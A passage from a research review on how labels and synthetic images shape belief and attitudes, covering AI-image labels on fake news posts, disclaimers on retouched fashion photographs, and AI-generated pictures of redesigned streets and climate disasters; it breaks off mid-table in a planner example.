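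Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested for the same thing with pictures. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 imitation Instagram posts. Six contained press photographs of real events, and six contained images that AI had generated or altered, such as one of Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the boxing ring. One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-generated" on three of the six AI images, and a third saw "Misleading" on three of them. For each post, the researchers asked participants, "Did the event shown in the image above actually take place?"

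The "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the labelled images by 0.27 standard deviations, and the "Misleading" label reduced it by 0.28. The text under "Misleading" also said that AI had made the image, so these results don't cleanly compare origin labels with harm labels. The effect of the "AI-generated" label was nearly twice as large as in Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment. One possible reason is that the German participants rated each post while they could still see the image, whereas the Americans answered after a series of unrelated questions.

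Labels also raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.057 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100), about a fifth of the direct effect. This separate study gives some support to Höltervennhoff and colleagues' result, but the two studies differ on what gained trust. In the German study, trust rose mainly for genuine photographs of real events, which is an improvement. The increase for unlabelled fakes was smaller and could be due to chance, although the study was too small to show that the two increases differ. In the other survey, among claims shown with genuine photographs, belief rose for the false ones but not for the true ones.

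The studies' results differ partly because they used different posts. Pawelczyk and colleagues included no genuine photographs with false captions, so they could not have detected the harm that Höltervennhoff and colleagues found. Their participants also saw labels on only half the fakes, so they had less reason to infer anything from a missing label than people who had heard about a labelling system. It is harder to explain why belief in true claims with genuine photographs rose in only one of the studies. Participants in Germany used a graded scale, which can register a small increase that doesn't change a yes-or-no answer. But the yes-or-no question did detect a change for false claims, so this explanation is incomplete.

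The German figures allow a rough calculation of how many fakes a platform has to label before labelling does more good than harm. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered belief in a fake by 0.091, and the presence of labels elsewhere raised belief in an unlabelled fake by about 0.011. If a platform labels a share *p* of its fakes, the average change in belief is:

$$-0.091\,p + 0.011\,(1 - p)$$

This is zero when *p* is about 11%. With the overall increase for unlabelled images, 0.019, the threshold is about 17%. Above that, labels reduce belief in fakes on average, even though they make unlabelled fakes slightly more convincing. The calculation assumes that the increase stays the same size however many fakes the platform labels, and it leaves out false captions on genuine photographs.

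Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy. When some true headlines were marked "Verified", the unmarked ones no longer gained credibility. The equivalent for pictures would be a "human-made" label, but a genuine photograph with a false caption would also qualify.

### Missed and forgotten labels

A label can have these effects only on people who take it in. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese et al., 2025) tested how many do. In the experiment, 2,870 British adults read the same article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. Some saw the original news agency photograph, with or without its credit. The others saw a closely matched picture made with OpenAI's DALL·E, with or without a line underneath identifying it as AI-generated. Participants chose whether to receive the site's weekly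 newsletter, then said whether the image was AI-generated.

| Picture with the article | Said it was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Agency photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Agency photograph, with credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Almost half the people who saw the label said afterwards that the picture was not AI-generated. They had spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, so most had time to read the label. Almost half of those who saw the uncredited agency photograph said that AI had made it. This does not necessarily show widespread suspicion, because participants had to answer yes or no from memory, with no "unsure" option, and people guessing at random would also have said "AI" about half the time.

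The label in this experiment raised the share of participants who said "AI" by only about six percentage points compared with the same picture unlabeled. If, say, one in four of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants had registered the "AI-Generated" label, its average effect of 0.14 would imply an effect of about 0.56 on those who did. A more prominent label might then help more than a better-worded one.

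Neither the labels nor the AI images reliably changed newsletter requests. But Adena and colleagues argue that this average combines two opposite effects. The AI image seemed to raise requests by about ten percentage points among people who misidentified the picture's origin and to lower them by about as much among those who identified it correctly.

This comparison is misleading because people who were right about the AI image thought it was synthetic, while people who were right about the photograph thought it was genuine. It therefore compares people who distrusted a picture with people who trusted one. The groups are reversed among people who were wrong. Adena and colleagues' further analysis supports this. Requests were about the same for both pictures among people who thought theirs was synthetic, and also among people who thought theirs was genuine.

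The remaining result is a correlation in which people who thought the picture was synthetic were less likely to want the newsletter and rated the site as less accurate and trustworthy. Their suspicion may have lowered their opinion of the site or resulted from a low opinion of it. A little evidence supports the first explanation, since participants rated the site's quality reliably lower when they saw the labelled AI image than when they saw the credited photograph. One participant who read the label wrote, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated".

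### Perception or stated opinion

An AI label may change how a viewer sees a picture, or it may only lower the opinion they report. Survey answers can't tell these apart. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment that tracked 30 participants' brain activity and eye movements to try to do so.

The brain recordings give weak evidence that labels change perception. Labelled faces produced a stronger early response, about 200 to 350 milliseconds after they appeared, and wrongly labelled faces also tended to produce a stronger response at 300 to 500 milliseconds. Both differences were small, and the interval for each included zero. The label sat in the corner of the picture, too far from the centre to read without moving the eyes, so the early response may have been to an extra white box rather than to what the label said. A later response,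 linked to emotional engagement, was the same in every condition.

The researchers' choice of faces may explain the response to wrong labels. Viewers who can't tell real faces from synthetic ones can't notice that a label is wrong, but the researchers used the 82 of 320 synthetic faces that an online panel had consistently judged to look artificial. Some participants in the laboratory may therefore have been able to see that "Made by a human" did not suit such a face.

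Eye movements changed more clearly. When a synthetic face had a label, people looked at about 4% more points in the picture, and each look was about 5% shorter, but they spent no longer on the picture overall. They may have been going back to the face to check it against the label, or they may have looked at more points because the label was one more thing to look at.

A 2023 study by Eiserbeck and colleagues, which the same paper summarises, found a larger effect. They showed people real photographs of faces and described some as AI-generated. When people believed a smiling face was AI-generated, most of the brain's usual early response to a smile disappeared, and later activity linked to deliberate evaluation increased. The description made no difference for angry faces.

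The two studies are compatible. The later one did not compare smiling faces with angry ones, so its portraits may have had little emotional effect for a label to weaken. If the difference between smiles and anger extends to other pictures, a label would weaken the effect of a cheerful scene more than that of a threatening one. That would be a problem because many of the fakes people worry about are meant to frighten or anger. But the evidence comes only from portraits without captions or claims, and a weaker response to a smile does not show whether a viewer believes an event took place.

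### How the picture was made and whether the claim is true

A label can tell viewers how a picture was made or whether the claim that goes with it is true. Wittenberg and colleagues asked participants how well their labels had done each. In the second experiment, people rated the AI label 0.65 standard deviations higher than the "could mislead" label for helping them understand how the content was made. Ratings for helping them judge whether it was true differed much less. People found every label at least somewhat helpful for judging truth, so they were drawing conclusions about truth even from labels that described only how the content was made.

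The conclusion was correct in those experiments because every AI image accompanied a false claim. Höltervennhoff and colleagues' participants drew the same conclusion from posts in which half the claims with AI images were true, so they rejected true claims.

According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, Gallegos and colleagues found that AI-written political messages can remain just as persuasive when readers recognise that AI wrote them. Unlike an argument, which can be sound whoever wrote it, a photograph is evidence of an event largely because a camera was there.

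The label "AI-generated" does not suit every fake. One picture in the German study showed Greta Thunberg holding a sign with an obscenity about Israel. The original sign read "Free Palestine", and someone had changed the words, possibly with ordinary editing software. "AI-generated" might therefore be false, and viewers who took it to mean that the whole scene was invented would be wrong. "Misleading" would be correct, but a note giving the original wording would be more useful than either label.

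Origin labels are easier for platforms to apply than harm labels, and are what disclosure laws such as the European Union's generally require. Several platforms ask users to declare AI content, or read metadata that some image generators attach to their files. Users can lie, and taking a screenshot removes the metadata. Even complete and accurate metadata would not show whether the caption is true, so someone has to check the claim before a platform can apply a harm label. Fact-checkers had already assessed the claims in every post Wittenberg and colleagues used.

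## Disclaimers on retouched photographs of bodies

Israel, France and Norway require labels on retouched photographs of models to protect how viewers feel about their own bodies, whereas platforms label AI images mainly to change what people believe about an event. Researchers have tested disclaimers on retouched photographs for more than a decade, mostly on young women, and in most experiments they haven't helped.

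Studies of these disclaimers usually measure body dissatisfaction, meaning unhappiness with one's weight or appearance. They usually use thin-ideal images, which show very thin, attractive models.

### Fashion spreads with a warning

An early study, *Reality check* (Slater, Tiggemann and colleagues, 2012), randomly assigned 102 women students to look at magazine fashion spreads with no label, a generic label saying that the picture had been digitally altered, or a specific label saying how. Both labels were about the picture itself, unlike the generic warning on John Carter's video. Women who saw either label reported lower body dissatisfaction than women who saw none, but their mood was no better.

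Tiggemann, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Warning*, tried to repeat this with 320 students at Flinders University in South Australia. They told the students the study was about how effective fashion shoots are. Each student marked how dissatisfied she felt with her weight and with her appearance on separate 100-millimetre lines, which were mixed with questions about mood to disguise the purpose. She then looked at 14 double-page spreads for 45 seconds each and marked the lines again.

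One group of 64 saw only products, such as shoes and perfume. The other four groups saw mostly thin models. One of these saw no label, and the other three saw "Warning: These images have been digitally altered" in small, large or very large type.

Women who saw the models ended up more dissatisfied than women who saw the products. The published statistics imply a difference of about 0.30 standard deviations, after adjusting for how each woman felt at the start. The labels made a difference of about 0.01 standard deviations, and the size of the labels didn't matter.

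Unlike Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments on AI labels, this one shows how much harm there was for a label to remove. But the margin of error on the labels' effect is about 0.28 either way, so the labels could have cancelled nearly all of the harm or nearly doubled it. If they halved the harm, an experiment of this size would have detected that less than one time in five.

The 2012 study had only about 34 women in each group, so labels had to lower dissatisfaction by roughly 0.42 standard deviations for the effect to count as reliable. That is more than the total harm from the pictures in the 2017 study. Tiggemann, who worked on both studies, lists chance among the possible explanations for the different results. She and her colleagues also suggest that fashion shoots had become more stylised between the two studies, and that women had learned more about retouching.

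### Fifteen experiments

Sarah McComb and Jennifer Mills, psychologists at York University, reviewed 15 experiments in *A systematic review on the effects of media disclaimers*. Eleven found that disclaimers made no difference to body dissatisfaction, three found a medium-sized benefit and one a small-to-medium harm, according to the university's *Disclaimers on retouched photos don’t solve problem of negative body image* (2019). *Labels to prevent the detrimental effects of media on body image* (2020), a systematic review and meta-analysis, also describes the findings as divergent.

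Counting results this way makes labels look worse than the evidence warrants, since small experiments often miss a modest benefit. But a label can only remove harm that the pictures cause, and they may cause most viewers very little. *Have You Taken the A4 Challenge?*, a paper on a Chinese social media trend that celebrates thinness, summarises two meta-analyses of idealised images in general. In one, such images increased body dissatisfaction by only 0.03 standard deviations on average, but by 0.34 in groups at risk of an eating disorder. In the other, which covered more than 200 studies, the correlation between media exposure and body dissatisfaction was 0.07 for women overall and 0.26 for women already dissatisfied with their bodies.

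If labels help anyone, then, it must be the vulnerable minority, but they have sometimes harmed these viewers. *Disclaimer labels on fashion magazine advertisements*, by Tiggemann, Slater and colleagues, reported that specific labels increased dissatisfaction among women who habitually compare their looks with other people's. McComb and Mills found that labels warning of harm to health or body image also made things worse for women who were already very dissatisfied. Women with restrictive eating habits ate fewer calories after seeing a model with such a warning than after seeing her without one. Few studies in this literature measure behaviour in this way, and most rely on ratings.

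Other labels have done no better. Tiggemann and Brown (2018) showed 340 students fashion advertisements with one of four labels or none. The first label said that the image had been altered, the second that such images might make women feel bad about themselves, and the third that the model was underweight. The fourth was a picture of a paintbrush. None reduced dissatisfaction, and the second and third instead made the models seem more realistic and increased comparison.

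Much of the evidence of harm comes from subgroups, and researchers who test several subgroups will sometimes find a harm by chance. The 2017 experiment also has a subgroup result that suggests a benefit. Women who had most strongly adopted thinness as a goal felt worse after seeing the models with no label or a small one, but this link disappeared with the larger labels. Average dissatisfaction was about the same whatever the label, so the larger labels probably helped these women and made the others feel slightly worse. Tiggemann and colleagues suggest that a label covering 7% of the page may distract people from the picture or irritate them.

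### Comparison without belief

Disclaimers are supposed to work by telling a woman that the picture is unrealistic, so that she stops comparing herself with the model and therefore feels no worse about her own body.

Tiggemann and colleagues measured perceived realism, comparison and body dissatisfaction separately. Labels didn't make the models seem less realistic or reduce how much women compared themselves with the models. Women who compared themselves more were more dissatisfied with their bodies afterwards (a correlation of 0.54), whether or not they had seen a label.

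One reason may be that the students already assumed magazines retouch their models, so the label gave them no new information. The scale also combined ratings of whether the models were realistic with ratings of whether they were "attainable for the average woman" and "a reasonable ideal for me". Someone can be sure that software altered a waist and still think it reasonable to want one like it.

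The later steps may fail too, because people compare themselves with a picture without first judging whether it is genuine. Tiggemann and colleagues cite Gilbert, Giesler and Morris (1995), who argued that people often compare themselves with others spontaneously, even when they realise the comparison is inappropriate, and have to undo it mentally afterwards. On this account, a label at best prompts people to undo the comparison, which takes time and effort, and 45 seconds per picture may not be enough.

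Even with a disclaimer, a retouched photograph is good evidence of what a magazine thinks its readers admire, though it is poor evidence of what the model looks like. A label saying that someone slimmed the model's thighs makes this clearer, because it shows that the ideal is thinner thighs. Mills similarly explains the harm that specific labels do by saying that they draw attention to the unrealistic body part and people "want what they cannot have".

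Eye tracking gives this idea only weak support. Bury, Tiggemann and Slater (2013), in another paper called *Reality check*, recorded where 60 women looked in fashion advertisements with no label, a generic label or one that named body parts. The women looked at the labels, so inattention is a poor explanation for the labels' failure. The three groups didn't differ in how long they looked at any part of the model's body. Bury and colleagues still thought the recordings showed women reading a specific label and then looking at the part it named. With about 20 women in each group, the test could easily have missed a real difference, but a pattern that researchers pick out from recordings is weak evidence that there was one.

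If comparison is the problem, giving viewers a different body to compare themselves with may work better than telling them to ignore the retouched one. A 2026 review of 59 studies by Marius Mauer and Meda Mucundorfeanu found that disclaimers had limited or inconsistent effects, according to a summary by Babeș-Bolyai University in Romania. Showing edited and unedited pictures side by side improved how people felt about their bodies more consistently, as did body-positive messages. Spearing and colleagues similarly suggest that people give up false information more readily when they have something to replace it with.

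### Influencers who don't exist

Image generators can invent people as well as retouch photographs of real ones. Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026) describes companies hiring AI influencers because they are cheap and can sell a drink in Brazil one night and a T-shirt in Tokyo the next day. The reporter also asked ChatGPT to slim her down in a photograph and found she still looked like herself.

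*Filtering Trust* (2026) describes a test in which 296 women who regularly used social media rated 10 AI-generated Instagram pictures of female content creators. The researchers told half of the women what part AI had played. Body satisfaction fell in both groups on two separate measures, with no reliable difference between the groups, even though one might expect a label to work better when nobody has the body in the picture.

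Trust in technology fell further among the women who knew about the AI, which suggests that they had read and accepted the notice. Missing or doubting it therefore can't easily explain why their body satisfaction still fell. But both groups saw idealised women, and no group saw something else, such as the products in the 2017 experiment, so some of the fall could come from answering questions about one's body twice in a few minutes.

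*Disclosures and literacy as determinants of AI-influencer recognition and well-being* (2026) reports a similar pattern in young adults. A disclosure and a short lesson about AI influencers each helped participants recognise them, but recognising them did not prevent harmful comparison. Participants who felt better informed after the lesson also reported higher well-being, but this correlation may arise because confident people give higher ratings on both questions.

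*Beyond the Label* (Mauer, 2026) also found that people compared themselves with real influencers in retouched pictures whether or not a label said the picture was retouched. In this online experiment in Germany, people felt worse about their bodies when they made the comparison. In focus groups in Germany and Romania, young Instagram users could point out signs of retouching and called the standards unrealistic, but still described measuring themselves against those standards. They also tended to think social media affected other people more than themselves.

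### The laws in Israel, France and Norway

Israel's 2012 "Photoshop law" requires advertisers who digitally make a model look thinner to say so in a prominent notice that covers at least 7% of the image. Tiggemann and colleagues designed their largest label to match this rule, and it did no better than the small one. The law also bans models with a body mass index below 18.5, as *Changing the course of comorbid eating disorders and depression* describes.

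France requires the words "Photographie retouchée" to accompany commercial photographs of models whose figures have been slimmed or thickened with software. The rule took effect on 1 October 2017 and aims to help prevent eating disorders by countering idealised and dangerous images of the body, according to CMS's *La mention « photographie retouchée » obligatoire à partir du 1er octobre 2017*. The fine is €37,500 and can rise to 30% of what the advertiser spent, according to the text that French Business Law reproduces.

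Norway's rule is the strictest of the three about what counts as retouching. Since 1 July 2022 it has applied to any advertisement, including a paid Instagram post, in which someone has altered the shape, size or skin of a body. The Norwegian Consumer Authority, which enforces the rule, says in its guideline that removing a single pimple or using a filter is enough to require a label. The standard label covers about 7% of the picture and normally goes in the upper left corner. Advertisers need no label for make-up, cosmetic treatment or flattering light, so a model can still look very different from usual in an unlabelled advertisement.

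According to the guideline, the rule has two purposes. One is to make viewers, especially young people, aware that the person in the advertisement differs from reality, but the experiments give little reason to expect that this awareness will protect them. The other is to reduce the use of retouched bodies in advertising. A label that doesn't help viewers could still do this if advertisers dislike carrying it, but experiments on viewers can't test whether it does.

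The effect of Norway's rule is hard to determine. In February 2023, seven months after it took effect, Zubi could not find the label on influencers' posts, although some brands had begun to use it (*Norwegian law says edited adverts must be flagged*, 2023). She asked whether influencers had stopped editing their commercial pictures or were hiding the edits better. Either would leave their posts without labels, so an evaluation would need the original files. The Consumer Authority can ask for these, because an advertiser it suspects of retouching has to prove otherwise.

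These laws may also miss people created entirely by an image generator, such as some influencers, because they have no original body to alter. The Norwegian guideline defines retouching as a change made while or after someone takes a picture, and the French rule concerns photographs of models whose figures have been changed with software.

### From feelings to facts

The warning on John Carter's confession removed almost two-thirds of its effect, whereas labels on fashion photographs usually don't reduce the photographs' effect by a detectable amount. Part of the reason is that learning Carter didn't confess gives people less reason to think he is guilty, but a woman can feel worse after seeing a picture of a thinner woman without being mistaken about any facts, so the label has no mistake to correct.

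The failure of retouching disclaimers is therefore weak evidence that AI labels will fail to correct false beliefs about events. It is better evidence about how labels affect attitudes, since viewers of the Nancy Pelosi deepfake may have reacted to her image much as women react to images of models. This inference calls for caution, though, because Nash's forged protest photographs didn't reliably change people's wish to attend a similar event.

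Pictures of bodies could also change people's beliefs about how common such bodies are, which these experiments barely tested. A woman who sees hundreds of slimmed waists may come to underestimate the average waist size, an error that a label ought to correct. Researchers could test this by showing people the same labelled and unlabelled pictures, then asking them to estimate the average waist size of women their age and to say how they feel about their own.

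## Synthetic pictures of streets that do not exist yet

A planner's picture of a redesigned street is a proposal, unlike a fashion photograph or a fake news picture, which presents its scene as real. Viewers know the street hasn't been built, so a label saying the picture is synthetic corrects little. The picture can still change how much they want the plan, how likely they think it is to happen, and what they think it would involve.

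### Car-free streets and a transport bill

*AI-generated visuals of car-free US cities help improve support for sustainable policies* (Dubey, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) tested such pictures on American adults. Participants read about a hypothetical bill proposing more investment in public transport, better sidewalks, and dedicated bus and bike lanes on major roads. According to Walsh, in *Sustainable policies get a boost from AI-generated visuals*, the bill would have cost $500 billion and aimed to halve car dependency. The researchers made the wording antagonistic because real proposals like this often become polarising.

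After each proposal, participants saw a "before" picture of an American street, such as the I-35 highway in Austin, Texas, and then an "after" slide. One group's slide had a brief description of the change, another's had a simple cartoon, and the last group's had a photorealistic version of the same street, which the researchers made by using OpenAI's DALL·E 2 to fill in parts of the original picture. The text and cartoon slides had little detail. PetaPixel's *People Support Car Bans When Shown AI Images* (2024) describes words such as "greener" and "bikeable", and rudimentary cartoons.

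Participants then rated their support for the bill from 1 to 10 and said whether they would sign a petition for it. The task took about two minutes, and the analysis covered 1,486 people.

| First study | Text | Cartoon | Photorealistic image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support, everyone | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Support, Republicans | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Republicans willing to sign a petition | 17.6% | 16.7% | 32.5% |

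The photorealistic images raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the text. Crude cartoons produced more than half of that gain, and the photorealistic images raised support only 0.13 more than the cartoons did (the interval runs from almost zero to about 0.26).

The Republican results look more dramatic but come from only 257 people. The petition percentages correspond to 27 of 83 people who saw the photorealistic images, 18 of 102 who read the text and 12 of 72 who saw the cartoons. Even with the photorealistic images, the average Republican still leaned slightly against the bill. The cartoons did not increase support among Republicans, so their benefit came from everyone else. The published figures imply that average support in that group was about 5.8 with text, 6.4 with cartoons and 6.7 with photorealistic images. Realism may matter more to people who start out opposed,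 but with groups this small, the pattern could also be due to chance.

Dubey and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,600 new participants, a preregistered plan and different images, made with Stable Diffusion. They report that the overall result replicated, but some of the effects among Republicans were not statistically significant. This time they also asked participants how much the slides had helped them imagine the bill's outcomes and how much they thought the bill would improve their lives.

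| Second study, ratings from 1 to 10 | Text | Cartoon | Photorealistic image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me imagine the outcomes | 7.0 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| The bill would improve my life | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.0 |

Dubey and colleagues conclude that the images work by helping people imagine how the bill could improve their lives. The cartoon results don't fully fit this explanation. People found the cartoons less helpful than the text for imagining the outcomes, but in the first study the cartoons raised support more. A cheerful picture may make people like a plan without helping them understand it.

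Metze and Rojas-Padilla (2024), in *Visualizing greener cities*, a commentary published with the study, ask whether the images succeeded because of their realism, colours, composition, the people in them or the story they told. Dubey and colleagues found the cartoons and the AI images similarly colourful, but accept that they differed in other ways. Participants knew the street was imaginary, but the researchers did not tell them that AI had made the images, although the commentary treats the images' origin as transparent.

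Dubey told Walsh that the images moved people "a little bit", which could still decide whether a petition succeeds. The team planned to test the effect next with real petitions or votes, since people can say they would sign without having to do it.

A photorealistic image might also seem less effective when compared with a better text. In *Learning about successfully implemented sustainability policies abroad*, American participants read either about how Paris had turned car infrastructure over to cyclists and pedestrians, or about car-centred planning in the United States. Reading about Paris increased support for similar policies at home. An account of a real city is evidence that such a change is possible, which a synthetic picture can't be. But in *From parking place to public space* (Götting, Liebe and Becker, 2025), a German survey experiment, describing a street redesign in terms of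 health, safety or beauty made no discernible difference to whether people accepted it, while giving them chances to participate increased acceptance.

### Imagining an event and expecting it

Psychologists were studying how imagining an event affects expectations long before image generators existed. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 undergraduates imagined the result of the 1976 presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. The students knew they were imagining a result because a psychologist had asked them to, so the exercise gave them no information about the election.

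In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, though their predictions of the team's win-loss record did not differ. Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event makes it seem more likely by supplying causes, so Carroll also asked some students to explain the imagined event, but this had no effect beyond that of imagining it.

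Carroll's interpretation was the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge events as more likely when they come to mind more easily. If that is right, events that are hard to imagine should seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*. People thought they were more likely to catch a disease with easily imagined symptoms, such as headaches, than one with hard-to-imagine symptoms, such as an inflamed liver. The same chapter describes an experiment in which homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

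In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) studied events that people imagined in their own futures. Thirty students each imagined 90 encounters, every one combining a person, a place and an object they knew. On the last day they imagined some events once and others four times, then rated how plausible each was from 1 to 5.

| Average plausibility | Imagined once | Imagined four times |
|---|---|---|
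| Positive events | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative events | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral events | 2.66 | 2.79 (not reliable) |

Repetition made emotional events seem as plausible as neutral ones. Students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to find the events easier to imagine, more detailed and more arousing. These are correlations across 30 people, so they don't show which of the three affects plausibility.

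The students judged negative events more likely after imagining them, though they can't have wanted them to happen, so imagining can affect expectation without working through desire. Photographs appear to work differently. In the price experiments by Newman and colleagues, they raised belief in future rises by about 10 percentage points and in future falls by only 1. For past prices, they raised belief in both directions, by 7 and 6 points. Participants mostly saw a price rise as good news, so a photograph seems to help people believe in a future they already hope for. A single picture of a green street may therefore shift people's expectations more than a picture of a flooded one, but participants in these experiments did not judge streets.

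Neither line of research measures whether people support a plan. Support depends on how likely the plan is to deliver what the viewer has in mind and on how good that would be. A simple version is:

$$\text{expected gain} = p \times B - C$$

Let *p* be the chance that the finished street turns out as the viewer imagines it, *B* how much better that would make their life, and *C* how much worse the project makes their life either way. Suppose *p* is 0.3, *B* is 10 and *C* is 4. The expected gain, *pB* − *C*, is −1, so the viewer opposes the plan. If a picture raises *p* to 0.5, the expected gain becomes +1. If it instead raises *B* to about 17, the expected gain is almost the same. Asking viewers only whether they support the plan therefore can't show whether the picture made them more confident in the outcome or made the outcome more appealing.

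Dubey and colleagues did not ask how likely the streets were to ever look like the pictures. Their question about improvement comes closer to measuring *B*, and the photorealistic images raised that rating by about 0.25 standard deviations compared with the text. The best reading is that the pictures made the outcome more desirable, though they may also have made it seem more likely.

### Disasters as drawings and as photographs

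Few experiments compare a photorealistic image with a drawing of the same scene. Guo and colleagues found only a correlation between realism and belief in false headlines, and the cartoons in the car-free study differed from the AI images in more than realism. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) made a closer comparison, using American participants and undesirable scenes.

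Participants in their first experiment saw a call for climate action on its own, with a schematic picture of a flooded city, or with a nearly photorealistic one. The two pictures were equally colourful and showed the same kind of flood, but they came from different generators. The researchers used ChatGPT for the schematic pictures because Midjourney tended to produce realistic images even when they asked for something simpler. The main measure was how willing people were to make personal sacrifices for the climate, on a seven-point scale.

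| Experiment | Text only | Schematic picture | Realistic picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (534 people): willingness to sacrifice | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 1: increase in fear, sadness, guilt and despair | – | 0.69 | 1.05 |
| 1: increase in feeling that the message threatened their freedom | – | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| 2 (552 people): increase in fear, sadness, guilt and despair | – | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| 2: increase in feeling that the message threatened their freedom | – | 0.42 | 0.62 |

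Realism made people feel more, but it didn't make them more willing to act. In the first experiment, neither picture reliably raised willingness after controlling for age, gender, politics and experience of disasters. In the second, the three groups did not differ reliably. Bünzli and Eppler argue that realistic pictures provoke two reactions that cancel out. Fear and guilt go with more willingness to make sacrifices, while people who feel pushed become angry and argue back, which psychologists call reactance. Random assignment shows that the pictures caused both reactions. But each reaction is only correlated with willingness, so the cancelling is plausible and has not been demonstrated.

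The third experiment tested what happens when people think AI made the picture. Of 1,494 participants, some saw only the text, some saw the realistic picture, and some saw the same picture labelled "created by artificial intelligence". Average willingness was 4.8 with text alone and 4.6 with the labelled picture, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people who saw the picture without a label, the 148 who took it for a photograph averaged 4.9, and those who suspected AI or were unsure averaged 4.3.

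Bünzli and Eppler emphasise that last figure and warn campaigners against undisclosed AI images. But participants sorted themselves into these two groups, and someone who already distrusts climate campaigns may be quicker to suspect AI. It is fairer to combine the groups, which gives an average of roughly 4.5 for everyone who saw the unlabelled picture, if the researchers split participants about evenly between the three conditions. The picture then lowered willingness by about 0.3 points compared with text alone, and labelling it made almost no difference. The label did reduce trust in the sender, to about the same level as among people who merely suspected AI.

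The studies of car-free streets and flooded cities had different results, but realism is only one of several possible reasons. Dubey and colleagues showed people a pleasant change and asked whether they supported a bill, while Bünzli and Eppler showed a threat and asked what people would give up. A picture of a nicer street is also less likely to feel like pressure than a picture of a flooded one. To isolate the effect of realism, a study would need to show both a better street and a flooded one as drawings and as photorealistic images, and ask the same questions about each.

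### Pictures of one's own street

Bünzli and Eppler's experiments used fictional cities, but other projects show disasters in places the viewer knows. In 2021, researchers at the Mila institute in Montreal launched This Climate Does Not Exist, a website that adds flooding, fire or smog to a picture of the user's home (Peoria Public Radio, 2021). Images of a familiar place may have a stronger effect. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) describe research in which people believed more strongly that an imagined event would happen when it fitted what they knew about their own lives.

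The evidence on familiar places is thin. Castillo, Rafner and Nockur asked 13 people to use an image generator to show a place flooded, either a place that mattered to them or a neutral one, and then interviewed them at length. Participants described strong emotions, deep reflection and an intention to act. The study had no comparison group and participants made the pictures themselves, so it is unclear how much of this came from the pictures. Bünzli and Eppler suggest that people may feel less manipulated by pictures they make themselves than by a campaign's. They also think a campaign that shows a viewer's own street could seem more manipulative than one that shows an invented city.

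Larger experiments have tested personalised text. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), 1,654 participants read either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from a hypothetical person in the future, who for some was a future child. The letters did not reliably raise support for climate policy or donations to a reforestation charity, and the child's letter did no better than the stranger's. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), 333 Americans spent about six minutes writing a personalised story with an AI about medical care delayed by cuts to science funding, while two other groups read a standard story or wrote about something unrelated. According to the paper's subtitle, such stories make distant policy risks "feel close". The researchers rightly measured this feeling separately from support for policies against the risk.

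### When a picture should change someone's mind

These pictures may correct what people would otherwise imagine. Someone who reads "dedicated bus and bike lanes" will probably picture the streets they already use, and that picture may be wrong. Dubey told Walsh, "Maybe people just don't know how good it could be." A person who has never lived in a walkable city may learn from a synthetic picture how much space a highway takes up, or that a bus lane leaves room for trees. If they then support the plan, they have a better reason than before, and it would be odd to call this a bias.

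Pictures can also convey measured facts. Climate Central, an American organisation that communicates climate science, makes flood images with a tool called FloodVision. The tool estimates the elevation of every pixel in a street scene from video, laser scans and GPS, then uses AI to draw the projected depth of water. The picture shows whether the water would reach a window, which is hard to judge from a forecast of "3 to 6 feet above ground level". If the forecast is sound, viewers who become more worried after seeing the picture are responding to information.

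DALL·E 2 had no such data about Austin. It generated a plausible-looking street without an engineer, a budget or a traffic model. The picture of a converted highway doesn't show where the traffic went, and it leaves out construction noise, parking disputes and maintenance costs. A person choosing between generated images will naturally keep the one with full-grown trees and good weather. Text can leave out the same things, and advocates have always written flattering descriptions, but a description doesn't have to specify the weather. A photorealistic image has to show some weather, along with hundreds of other details nobody has decided, and viewers can't tell which details belong to the plan.

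The omissions can also narrow what people consider. *How Does GenAI "See" Climate Change* (2025), a study of AI pictures for climate journalism, raises the possibility that such images constrain transformative action. A single attractive picture of a boulevard may similarly stop people from asking what else the street could become.

An experiment could test whether a picture raises support for a street plan because of things the plan determines, such as the layout, or things it doesn't, such as the weather. It could show residents the same redesigned street in June sunshine and in November rain, each with mature trees and with saplings. Residents who respond to the layout should support the plan about equally in all four versions. If support falls in the rain, part of the original gain came from the sunshine. The rainy picture is a fair comparison because people will also use the street in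 November. Researchers could also compare what residents expected from a picture with how they rate the street a year after it opens.

### A planner with three options

Suppose a planner wants to replace a row of parking spaces with trees and a wider pavement. A resident rates the current street 5 out of 10. The planner knows of three possible outcomes, depending on funding.

| Outcome | Chance | Resident's rating, ignoring parking |
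|---|---|---|
| Wide pavement, benches and mature trees | 20% | 9 |
| Wide pavement and saplings | 50% | 6 |
| Painted lines and bollards | 30% | 4 |

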